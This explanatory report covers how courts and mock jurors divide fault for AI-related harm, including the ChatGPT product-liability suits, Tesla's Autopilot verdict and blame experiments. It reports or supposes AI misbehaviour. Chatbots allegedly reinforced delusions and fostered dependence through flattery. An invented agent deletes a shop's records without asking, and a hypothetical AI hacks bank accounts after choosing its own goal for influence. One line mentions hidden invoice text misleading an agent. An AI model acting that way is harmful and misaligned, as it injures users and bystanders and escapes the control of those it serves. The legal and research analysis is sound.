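In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or contributed to psychological decline, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

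OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, which Matthew Raine opposed. The order paused all twelve cases, including any arguments about whether the complaints were legally adequate, until a coordination judge took over. Coordination avoids repeated work and contradictory rulings, but it may have delayed the first test of OpenAI's defences. Lawyers who requested coordination expected the company to raise the same defences in each of their cases, so an early ruling on misuse could affect many families.

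In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The lawsuits allege that ChatGPT confirmed his false belief that she was spying on him. Her estate's suit in state court is one of the coordinated cases, and his estate sued in federal court. In April 2026 OpenAI failed to stop the federal case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The decision only allowed the case to continue.

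A jury could greatly reduce any compensation to Soelberg's estate because he used ChatGPT and killed someone. His mother did nothing wrong, so a jury could not reduce her estate's compensation for misuse of the product. But OpenAI could still owe her estate less if it persuades a jury to put most of the fault on her son.

A similar case began in Florida in May 2026. Vandana Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba, died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and she says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known about the plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The foreseeability argument here concerns one person's crime, whereas in the Raines' case OpenAI also had months of messages from the victim himself.

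### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, while its products were harmful. The states also accuse it of using flattery and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

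The misuse defence is less useful against a state's claim that OpenAI deceived consumers, because such claims mainly concern what the company told the public. A state can generally prove deception without proving that it caused a particular death. A victory could force OpenAI to change its products or advertising, but any penalties would normally go to the state, so families would still have to win their own cases.

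Four more people sued OpenAI in San Francisco on the same day as the states, and their lawyers expect those cases to join JCCP 5431.

### No verdict on the user's fault

No court in these cases appears to have decided how much fault a chatbot's user bears for their own injury or death, and no jury appears to have considered the question. Judge Conway assessed Garcia's allegations before trial, the San Francisco order dealt with procedure, and the April ruling allowed a case to proceed. The companies have made detailed accusations against users in court filings but have not yet had to support them with evidence at trial.

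The verdict closest to these suits is about social media. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. The court had also rejected Meta's argument that Section 230 barred the claims. The verdict suggests that jurors can hold a company responsible for design that encourages heavy use, though a chatbot's replies to a suicidal user raise different questions about causation.

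### What companion users say about responsibility

Some regular chatbot users recognise the pattern of companies blaming users. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 adults who had used AI companions for four months to five years. Some used companion apps such as Replika and Nomi.AI, and others used general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Several participants had encountered unwanted sexual or violent content. One said that when users reported such problems on a company's forum, the lead developer suggested that they must have prompted it themselves. Another said a Replika moderator answered a complaint with legal language and suggested that the user had probably tried to get around the app's restrictions. The researchers did not try to verify these accounts. Some users may have prompted what they later complained about, but only the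 company can easily check its systems, so users have little chance of rebutting the accusation.

Eom and colleagues conclude that responsibility "runs inversely to control". The companies decide how a companion behaves, what it remembers and whether it continues to exist, while users are left to manage their own dependence and distress. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, one participant described the change as having a companion torn from their arms.

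The participants understood many of the risks. They described the companions as addictive and too ready to agree, and some regularly reminded themselves that they were talking to software. They kept using the companions because they valued the relationship. This is reason to doubt that warnings alone will protect people already attached to a chatbot, even when they read and believe the warnings.

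The interviews also give some support to OpenAI's concern about ending conversations. Some participants felt stigmatised when a safety system abruptly changed the chatbot's tone, and one said it felt like a punishment for having a feeling. A design that cuts off every mention of distress could drive such users away from help. Participants still supported some safeguards. One favoured intervention in cases of suicide but opposed restrictions that would remove the chatbot's personality, and several favoured age limits but disagreed about how to check ages.

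The study recruited only adults, from Reddit communities for people interested in AI companions, so it leaves out most people who stopped using them after serious harm. It also cannot show how a 16-year-old in crisis would respond to a safeguard. One participant who works with teenagers doubted that age checks would keep them out, saying they always find a way. If that is right, companies should also design their chatbots for the teenagers who get past the checks.

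## A jury divides fault between a driver and Tesla

OpenAI has not yet had to prove misuse to a jury, but Tesla has tried a similar defence at trial. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided the fault for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. It assigned 67 percent to the driver, George McGee, and 33 percent to Tesla. McGee was using the system, while the victims, Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, were bystanders.

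### The crash

On 25 April 2019 McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida. Judge Beth Bloom set out the facts before trial in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with steering that keeps the car in its lane. On Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road, Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Pressing it overrode the cruise control but left the steering on, and the dashboard displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

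He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended at a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple. Benavides, who was 22, died, and Angulo suffered severe injuries.

The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about eleven seconds at his speed.

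### The case against Tesla

Tesla warned drivers in the owner's manual to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, but its software let them turn it on along Card Sound Road. The victims' experts said Tesla should have used geofencing, which disables a feature outside the areas it is meant for.

Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that only one of more than 70 models with driver assistance had geofencing in 2019. That model was a Cadillac that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Tesla also said that its system followed lane markings and did not depend on maps. But the car already applied a lower speed limit away from highways, so it had some way to distinguish types of road. Tesla could probably have used that information to restrict Autopilot further.

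The victims' second complaint was about how Autopilot checked attention by detecting hands on the steering wheel. A driver who ignored repeated warnings got a "strikeout", which locked him out of the system. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued with Autopilot on. On his last trip he had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use.

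Tesla argued that McGee was in control because the sensors detected his hands on the wheel continuously for the last twenty seconds. The same fact also supports the victims' case, because a driver can pass that check while looking at the floor, so it does not measure attention. Tesla's better reply is that only four cars on the market in 2019 used cameras to watch the driver.

The victims also blamed Tesla's advertising. In one commercial, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. The US road safety regulator later concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, noting that other carmakers generally used more modest terms such as "assist".

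There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial or heard Musk's statements. He testified that he knew it was his job to react to stop signs, but that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. He seems to have understood his duty but overestimated what the car would do if he neglected it.

### Tesla's answer

Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash. He drove that road every week and had always needed to brake for the stop sign himself. This time he was speeding, with his foot on the accelerator and his eyes off the road. Tesla said that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that the victims' lawyers never tried to name one. Emergency braking at the time reacted only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and extending it to other obstacles would have made cars brake for hazards that did not exist. The sensors had detected the Tahoe, but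 the software that processed the detection was collecting data for future features and could not control the car.

This is a good answer to the claim that the car should have braked, but a weaker one to the complaints about roads and attention, which concern whether Autopilot should have been running at all. Tesla's best response to those complaints is that McGee might have crashed anyway. The victims' experts conceded that he might have been distracted without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. A driver who has to steer has more reason to leave a phone on the floor, but nobody can prove what McGee would have done.

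Under the Path Model, McGee's larger share of the fault is easy to defend. He had a duty to watch the road and eleven seconds to see the junction. He also controlled the speed, so he is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, an operator blamed for a failure they barely controlled. Tesla's share is defensible too, because the company had a record of his inattention and could have changed the software.

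### Why Tesla's bill was larger

The jury set compensatory damages, the money meant to make up for the victims' losses, at $129 million, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025). *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, reports that $59 million was for Benavides's parents and $70 million was for Angulo.

McGee's 67 percent of the total comes to $86.4 million and Tesla's 33 percent to $42.6 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so each percentage point of fault that the jury put on McGee instead of Tesla saved the company $1.29 million. McGee was not a defendant, and Fortune (2025) reports that he had settled separately with Angulo and the Benavides family. The victims receive his share only to the extent that the settlement covered it. If Florida had applied joint and several liability, Tesla could have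 owed them the whole $129 million.

Tesla still owed more because the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Courts do not divide these by percentage of fault, and the jury could impose them only on Tesla because McGee was not on trial. Tesla's total came to $242.6 million. It had refused the victims' offer to settle for $60 million.

A company with a third of the fault can still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, though the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. It is less clear that Tesla's conduct was bad enough. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of recklessness comparable to manslaughter, which is hard to find in design choices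 that most carmakers shared. A Florida appeals court refused punitive damages earlier in 2025 in *Tesla v. Banner*, and Tesla says the evidence in the two cases was practically identical.

### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, which does not appear to have ruled yet.

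Part of the dispute is over how to calculate the cap on punitive damages. Florida law generally limits them to three times compensatory damages, and the parties had also agreed on a limit before the trial. Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that Tesla counts only its own share of the compensatory damages, while the victims count all of them. Tesla therefore calculates a cap of $127.7 million, and the victims calculate one of $387 million, which would allow the $200 million award to stand.

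| Possible result | Compensatory damages owed by Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict upheld | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's part | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages limited to the size of Tesla's part | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | $0 | $42.6 million |
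| No punitive damages, and the victims' losses revalued at $69 million | $22.8 million | $0 | $22.8 million |
| Tesla found not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under Tesla's reading of the cap, the company would gain even more by blaming the driver. Each percentage point of fault moved to McGee would reduce the most Tesla could owe by $5.16 million, because the cap would fall along with Tesla's compensatory damages.

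The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in its supporting brief, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), that such verdicts will discourage companies from adding safety features. This objection is weaker because the victims did not object to driver assistance itself. They complained, among other things, that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads where its own manual told them not to.

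The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also backed Tesla, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026) ("Model S on Autopilot kills bystander, Tesla ordered to pay $240 million"). The same report says a Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems failed in March 2026.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggested that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver might not persuade juries. No later Autopilot verdict appears to have tested this. In 2026, Tesla settled another lawsuit over an Autopilot death (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports that the Ninth Circuit undid a class action by consumers who said Tesla had misled them about its cars' self-driving abilities.

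### Who people blame when a car drives itself

Five years before the verdict, Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) predicted in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* that juries would be too lenient with carmakers. They had people read about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Cars with shared control had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to watch and step in, and one of the two was a machine.

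In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Readers mostly blamed whoever swerved, whether human or machine. In others, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, and readers blamed the human more than the machine. The Key Largo crash is closer to the second kind of story, although McGee was also controlling the speed.

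The machine was held less responsible when a human was supervising it. On a 100-point scale combining blame and causal responsibility, a fully automated car that failed to avoid the pedestrian scored 75.6, while a machine that made the same mistake under human supervision scored 59.5.

The extra blame for humans was about 17 points in each of the first two studies but only 2.6 points in the last, which used realistic news articles and a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. People seem inclined to blame the human more, but the last result suggests the effect may be small among the general public.

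Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found the opposite tendency in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*. Across two studies, 515 participants read about mistakes by either a human driver or an automated car, and overall they blamed the automated car more. The difference was small, and in the second study it was inconclusive for simple driving situations.

Differences in experimental design may explain the gap. Franklin and colleagues' automated car had no supervisor, so participants could not shift blame to a human in the car. Awad and Levine's participants judged crashes in which a human was supposed to prevent the machine's mistakes. They also rated both drivers in the same crash, which invites comparison, while Franklin and colleagues' participants each rated only one kind of driver. People may therefore judge a machine harshly when it drives alone and more gently when a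 human is responsible for catching its errors.

Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard, but they did not test this. *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,647 people in which judgements about the effort made to prevent an accident also strongly affected blame. This helps explain why evidence about strikeouts and warnings could matter at a trial.

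The Miami jury assigned the larger share of fault to the driver, as Awad and Levine would have expected, but also assigned some to Tesla. Jurors heard detailed evidence about the company's decisions, while study participants read only a short story. Jurors also had to make the shares add up to 100 percent, whereas participants could give both drivers a high score. One verdict cannot show how another jury would treat a driver with no strikeouts.

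### Supervising a car and supervising an AI agent

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* that it is unreasonable to expect drivers to stay vigilant and take over immediately when the automation fails. McGee's case does not test this claim, because he would have had time to react if he had been looking. A user watching an AI agent may have much less time, since an agent can send a file before the user has read what it is doing.

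The verdict supports the view that telling users to supervise does not end a company's responsibility when it can foresee that they won't. Tesla had McGee's strikeouts on record. An agent's provider may have logs showing that a user approves every request within a second, and would then struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee the inattention. Neither a click on "yes" nor a hand on the wheel shows that a person is paying attention.

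Limits on where a system works are harder to apply to AI agents than to cars. Tesla could enforce its highway rule because software can often detect what kind of road a car is on. Anthropic's advice to keep sensitive files away from Cowork is harder to enforce because the software may not be able to identify those files until it opens them. A limit on where files can go, like the one Anthropic later added, does not require identifying which files are sensitive.

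Users of AI agents usually deserve a smaller share of the fault than McGee. Drivers need a licence, and traffic law sets out their duties. McGee could have seen the stop sign by looking up, whereas Ruth could not have seen the white text in the invoice however carefully she watched. McGee is more like a user who turns off an agent's safeguards and then ignores its warnings.

Benavides and Angulo suffered physical harm, which product liability law clearly covers, but American courts often refuse product liability claims for purely financial losses. Paul, the baker, might have to prove negligence instead. He would be unlikely to win punitive damages, because the standard for them is comparable to the one for manslaughter. Under the Miami jury's split and Florida's rule, the deployer would owe him only $33,000 of his $100,000.

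## An experiment in which mock jurors divide fault between victim, user, company and AI

The Miami jury could divide fault only between people and companies, because software is not a legal person. Some jurors may have blamed Autopilot itself, but the verdict doesn't show whether they did or whose share grew as a result. Nguyen and colleagues recreated this situation in an experiment reported in November 2026. They let 199 Americans acting as jurors assign fault to an AI system, then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and recorded how they reassigned that fault. They called it "blame leakage" when the fault moved to the victim or the user instead of the company behind the AI.

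### The four cases

Each participant judged two of four invented cases. In every case the victim loses $100,000 and sues both the person who used the AI system and the company that built and offered it. Neither defendant meant any harm.

- In the fake kidnapping, a fan makes recordings of a TikTok influencer crying that someone has kidnapped her. He makes one with the AI system and the others with ordinary voice-cloning software, then shares them on a fan forum. A scammer plays one to her husband, who sends $100,000 without calling her. Nobody can tell which recording the scammer used.
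- In the weight-loss case, a man with a kidney condition follows a diet that a friend got from the AI system, ignoring its warning that people with kidney conditions should see a doctor first. He also fasts one day a week, which was the friend's own idea, and the fasting puts him in hospital.
- In the leaked manuscript, an author emails his unpublished novel to a friend, an editor, who uploads it to the AI system to have feedback written. The company trains on uploads unless users opt out. The system later reproduces long excerpts for strangers, and the author's publisher cancels his book deal.
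- In the data loss, a shop owner shares a web server with a restaurant owner and neither labels nor backs up the files. The restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix his slow website without mentioning the shop's data. The agent deletes old records to free up space, most of them the shop's, without asking anyone.

The researchers wrote the kidnapping and weight-loss cases so that the company had not contributed to the harm. The diet was safe, and there was no evidence that the scammer had used the AI recording. In the other two cases, the company's product did contribute.

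Before judging the cases, participants learned a simplified version of legal fault. An act counts as fault if a careful person would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. They practised on a case about a pensioner whose benefits a thief had stolen. Publishing his Social Security number online counted as fault on his part, but cheating his sister out of an inheritance did not, because it had nothing to do with the theft.

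The experiment had three rounds. In round one, participants divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. In round two, they learned that the AI could not bear fault and divided the fault among the other three. In round three, they learned how the law turns fault into money and divided it again, while a calculator showed what each defendant could owe.

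### How much fault the AI received

Each participant gave verdicts on two cases, and about 36 percent put some fault on the AI system in at least one. After the researchers removed the verdicts of participants who had misread the facts, 389 remained, and participants put some fault on the AI in 97 of them. They did so in about 40 percent of verdicts on the leaked manuscript and 37 percent on the data loss, but in only 16 percent on the kidnapping and 10 percent on the weight-loss plan.

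Participants who blamed the AI disagreed about its relationship to the company. One assigned 65 percent of the fault to the agent that deleted the shop's records, because it had not checked with anyone. This participant saw no reason to blame the company separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another assigned the same agent 35 percent but reasoned that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. A company would prefer jurors who think like the first participant, because they treat the software's independence as a reason not to blame its maker.

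Believing that AI systems have minds does not seem to explain why some participants blamed the AI more than others. At the end of the experiment, the researchers asked participants how far the AI systems they use can plan, control themselves, and feel pain or pleasure. Those who gave higher ratings put only slightly more fault on the AI. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match, and both could be zero.

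With the AI removed, the average verdict in the kidnapping case was close to the researchers' planned split of about 20 percent for the couple and 80 percent for the fan. Participants thus judged the husband, who paid without ringing his wife, much less harshly than television viewers judged Anne Deneuchatel. Participants had a known person to blame, the fan, and had read that his recordings made the scam possible.

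The mock jurors were harsher on the man with the kidney condition, assigning him 64 percent of the fault on average, compared with the 50 percent the researchers had planned. He had read a warning that named his own illness. In a state that denies compensation to victims who bear half the fault or more, the average verdict would leave him with nothing. The shop owner received 41 percent, although he had ignored two emails recommending backups.

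The Path Model predicted which party would receive more fault. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about each party's role in the harm. When their answers placed one party above another, the higher party received at least as much fault in 84 percent of comparisons, compared with 58 percent when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. But two parties with identical answers received similar shares only 37 percent of the time. Jurors who agree that a company and a user could both have prevented a loss may still disagree widely about how much each should pay.

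### Where the AI's share went

In round one, three participants divided fault for the leaked manuscript the same way, assigning 10 percent to the author, 40 percent to the company, 35 percent to the friend who uploaded the novel and 15 percent to the AI. Each then reassigned the AI's 15 percent differently.

Participant P167 gave all of the AI's share of the fault to the company, raising the company's share from 40 to 55 percent. P099 thought the people and the company should split the AI's share, and ended with 12 percent for the author, 47 for the company and 41 for the friend. P033 put 25 percent on the author, 30 on the company and 45 on the friend. This cut the company's share by 10 points, even though its product could no longer be at fault.

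Nguyen and colleagues measured leakage in two ways. The absolute measure compares each verdict with one in which the company takes over all of the AI's fault, as in P167's. If *a* is the AI's share in round one and the company's share then grows by *d*, the leakage is

*a* − *d*

For P033 this is 15 − (−10) = 25 points, of which the author received 15 and the friend 10. P099's verdict leaked 8 points.

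The proportional measure compares each verdict with one in which the three remaining shares grow by the same factor until they total 100. Dividing 10, 40 and 35 by 0.85 gives 11.8 percent for the author, 47.1 for the company and 41.2 for the friend. P099's verdict matches these figures after rounding, so it shows no proportional leakage. P033's verdict still shows 17 points of leakage, about 13 to the author and 4 to the friend.

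The table applies these shares to the author's $100,000 loss. It assumes comparative negligence and proportionate liability, so everyone bears only their own share.

| Verdict without the AI | Author's own share | Company owes | Friend owes | Author collects if the friend has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company takes over the AI's fault (P167) | $10,000 | $55,000 | $35,000 | $55,000 |
| All shares grow in proportion | $11,765 | $47,059 | $41,176 | $47,059 |
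| P033 | $25,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 | $30,000 |

Even if both defendants can pay, P033's verdict costs the author $15,000 more than P167's. If the friend has no money, it costs the author $25,000 more, and the company saves the same amount.

By the absolute measure, fault leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, or 73 percent. It went only to the victim in 23, only to the user in 31 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27 percent. It went only to the victim in 10, only to the user in 13 and to both in 3. The proportional count leaves out two verdicts that had put all the fault on the AI, because they had no other shares to enlarge.

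### Which figure to believe

The two figures differ so much because they rest on different views of what should happen to the AI's share. The proportional view has support in American law, where courts and statutes that redistribute the share of a defendant who cannot pay usually do so in proportion to the others' fault. But such a defendant is a separate party, whereas the AI system is something the company built and sold.

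The absolute view treats the system more like an employee. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64 percent. Nguyen and colleagues argue that because an employer cannot escape liability by pointing to an employee's independent decisions, a company should not be able to escape it by pointing to its software's. They do not fully commit to this view and use it mainly as a point of comparison.

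The absolute measure overcounts in one respect. The company had not contributed to the harm in the kidnapping and weight-loss cases, so participants who did not pass the AI's fault to it may have been reading the facts correctly. About 25 of the 97 verdicts that blamed the AI came from those two cases. Even if participants withheld some of the AI's fault from the company in all 25, they must also have done so in at least 46 of the other 72 (64 percent), where the company's product had contributed to the harm.

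The 27 percent is better evidence that some people actively turn against the victim or user, because rescaling the shares alone cannot produce it. Some of it may still be ordinary second thoughts, since the experiment had no comparison group that blamed the AI and then judged the case again with the AI still available to blame.

Small shifts of fault onto the victim matter most where the law has a threshold. A participant who assigns the victim no fault in round one and 2 percent in round two has barely changed their mind, but under contributory negligence the victim loses the whole $100,000.

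### What jurors did when they learned the rules

Jurors who know about such a threshold might adjust their verdict to get the victim paid. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in round three. A third of the participants learned only the rules that divide money smoothly. Each of the others learned one rule with a threshold:

- contributory negligence
- a rule that bars victims with 50 percent of the fault or more
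- joint and several liability, under which any defendant with at least 1 percent can owe everything the victim is entitled to
- a version of joint and several liability that applies only to a defendant with at least 51 percent

Few participants moved a verdict across the threshold. Among people who had learned such a rule, 10 of 258 verdicts (3.9 percent) crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3 percent) in the comparison group. Nine of those ten helped the victim. The estimated effects of the four rules ranged from 0.6 to 6.8 percentage points, and none was distinguishable from zero. Pooling all four gave an estimated increase of 3.9 points in verdicts that favoured the victim, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 7.6.

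The participants who crossed a threshold did not say that money was the reason. One raised the company's fault for the leaked manuscript from 10 to 51 percent, the lowest figure at which the company could owe the whole award. This participant's reason was that the company might have led the friend to believe the manuscript was safe, a possibility not mentioned in the case. Another cut the shop owner's fault from 50 to 49 percent, which restored his right to compensation, and gave almost word for word the same explanation as in the previous round.

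The small effect is fairly striking because participants could watch the dollar amounts change as they typed. But the test was weak for some rules. In the cases that tested contributory negligence, only 23 percent of verdicts had assigned the victim between 1 and 20 percent of the fault, the range in which the researchers thought a sympathetic juror might drop the share to zero. The rest had assigned the victim either no fault or too much for a juror to overlook.

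Real verdicts give some evidence that juries respond more strongly to the rule than mock jurors do. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Best and Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim in states where this would bar compensation. That study compared different states, so something other than the rule may explain the difference. Real jurors can also tell one another how a figure of 50 percent would affect compensation, which participants in the experiment could not do.

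### The proposal for joint and several liability

Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow exception to the ordinary rules on sharing losses. If two or more parties carelessly deployed or used a generative AI system and together caused a single unintended harm, the victim could collect the full award from any of them. Nevada and Oregon normally make each careless defendant pay only its own share, but both already have similar exceptions for harm from hazardous substances.

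The exception would help when jurors shift fault to a user who cannot pay. Under P033's verdict, the author is entitled to $75,000. If the friend has no money, the author collects only $30,000 under proportionate liability but could collect all $75,000 from the company under the proposal.

The proposal would not restore what the author lost through leakage to himself, so he would still receive $15,000 less than under P167's verdict. The researchers acknowledge that it does nothing for the 23 verdicts, about a quarter of those that blamed the AI, in which fault leaked only to the victim.

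The proposal also does more than correct for blame leakage. P033 originally put 55 percent of the fault on the company and its AI together, but the company could have to pay 75 percent of the loss. That may be the right result if either an injured author or a company that can insure itself must bear the loss, but the reason for it is the friend's poverty, not blame leakage.

Users also face a risk, because the exception covers them if they are careless, not only deployers. If the company in the manuscript case went bankrupt, the friend could owe $75,000 for uploading one file. An exception that applied only to companies would avoid this.

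A more basic difficulty is that a company must be at fault before it can owe anything. The participant who put 65 percent on the agent and saw no separate reason to blame its maker might have assigned the company zero once the AI was removed from the form. The shop owner would then recover nothing from the company, even under joint and several liability. Adding the AI's share to the company's, as courts do with employees, would solve this. But jurors would first have to assign the AI a share, and verdict forms do not include one.

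Nguyen and colleagues concede that their exception could burden small developers and slow innovation. They think the stronger incentive to prevent and insure against harm would outweigh these drawbacks, but their experiment did not test how companies would respond. The experiment supports their narrower claim that jurors would probably not invent fault to make a company with money pay. When the company had done nothing to cause the harm, joint and several liability changed the share of verdicts that blamed it by only 0.6 percentage points.

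### What a mock jury leaves out

The researchers gave participants one paragraph about each case, then one-line statements of who could have prevented what. Real jurors hear lawyers dispute those points. In the Raines' suit, for example, the parties disagree about whether OpenAI's safeguards failed or Adam got around them. Participants also decided alone, whereas a jury that had to agree might have talked P033 out of blaming the author or been persuaded by P033.

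The sample was not typical of American jurors. Nguyen and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and accepted only people with at least a bachelor's degree who had completed between 100 and 1,000 earlier studies. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 quit before finishing. The figures on leakage come from only 97 verdicts by 74 people, too few to show reliably whether the pattern differs between kinds of harm.

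In all four cases, the user was a defendant and someone else was the victim, so shifting fault to the user increased what the user owed and did not reduce the victim's award. Many people harmed through AI are both user and victim, such as Jake Moffatt or the person whose loan file Claude Cowork uploaded. If the author had uploaded the novel himself, and P033 had added the two shares, he would have been 70 percent at fault. He would have received $30,000 under comparative negligence and nothing in a state that bars recovery by victims who are at least half at fault. The experiment did not include such a case, so nobody knows whether jurors would add the shares this way.

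### Blame for the user when the developer appears

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by contrast added the company to the list of possible culprits. They ran five experiments with British and American participants, also from Prolific. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so a higher score for one did not force a lower score for another.

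An experiment with about 160 participants varied how much the user had decided. When the user ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When the user only asked for money and the AI chose the method, the user received 50 and the AI 74. In a third version, the AI also set its own goal after concluding that money would give it more influence, and the user still received 49.

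That last score is hard to defend under the Path Model, because the user neither asked for money nor suggested a crime, and could hardly have foreseen that a conversation would end in a bank robbery. Participants blamed the AI far more when it acted independently than when it followed orders, but they did not reduce the user's blame any further when the user no longer set the goal.

Carro and Lagnado then added the developer to the story for another 159 participants. In one version, the user ordered the hacking and the developer had released the system despite security tests showing that it could attack banks. In the other, the user asked only for money and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants rated the user lower than in the earlier experiment. The drop was significant when the user had asked only for money, and smaller when the user had ordered the hacking. Ratings of the AI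 barely changed.

The fall is more impressive because the innocent user in this story had an extra failing, leaving the AI running unsupervised. Participants considered the developer about as much a cause of the losses as the AI, although the developer was much further from the theft.

In a fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the same AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user who had only asked for money received 28 points of blame instead of 50, though the request and the theft were the same. The researchers suggest that participants spread responsibility over more parties. If so, the blame a user receives depends partly on how many other parties the story names, as well as on what the user did.

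This gives some support to the idea that victims of deepfake scams are more open to blame when there is no known developer. The evidence is indirect because the user in these experiments was never the victim. The comparisons are also between experiments with different participants, and a score of 50 out of 100 does not correspond to half the damages.

Carro and Lagnado's results are consistent with those of Nguyen and colleagues. Users received less blame when people could also blame a company, and more when people could no longer blame the AI. A lawyer for an injured person therefore has good reason to present evidence about the company's testing and design choices at trial, even when the user's mistake is easy to prove. The results differ for the AI. Carro and Lagnado's participants mostly rated it more blameworthy than the user, whereas three quarters of the verdicts in the mock-juror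 study assigned it no fault. Nguyen and colleagues had trained their participants in legal fault, while Carro and Lagnado asked for everyday judgements of blame.

### Humanlike language

News reports and companies often describe AI systems as thinking or deciding, and critics worry that this helps companies avoid blame. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes opinions. They analysed responses from 815 Americans, each of whom read seven or eight pages of articles. For four of the five groups, the articles explained either language models or recommendation systems, with or without humanlike wording. One humanlike passage said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version mentioned only the mechanisms behind the models.

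Before and after reading, participants saw short accounts of harm and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. In one account, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, and the customer arrives to find the restaurant closed.

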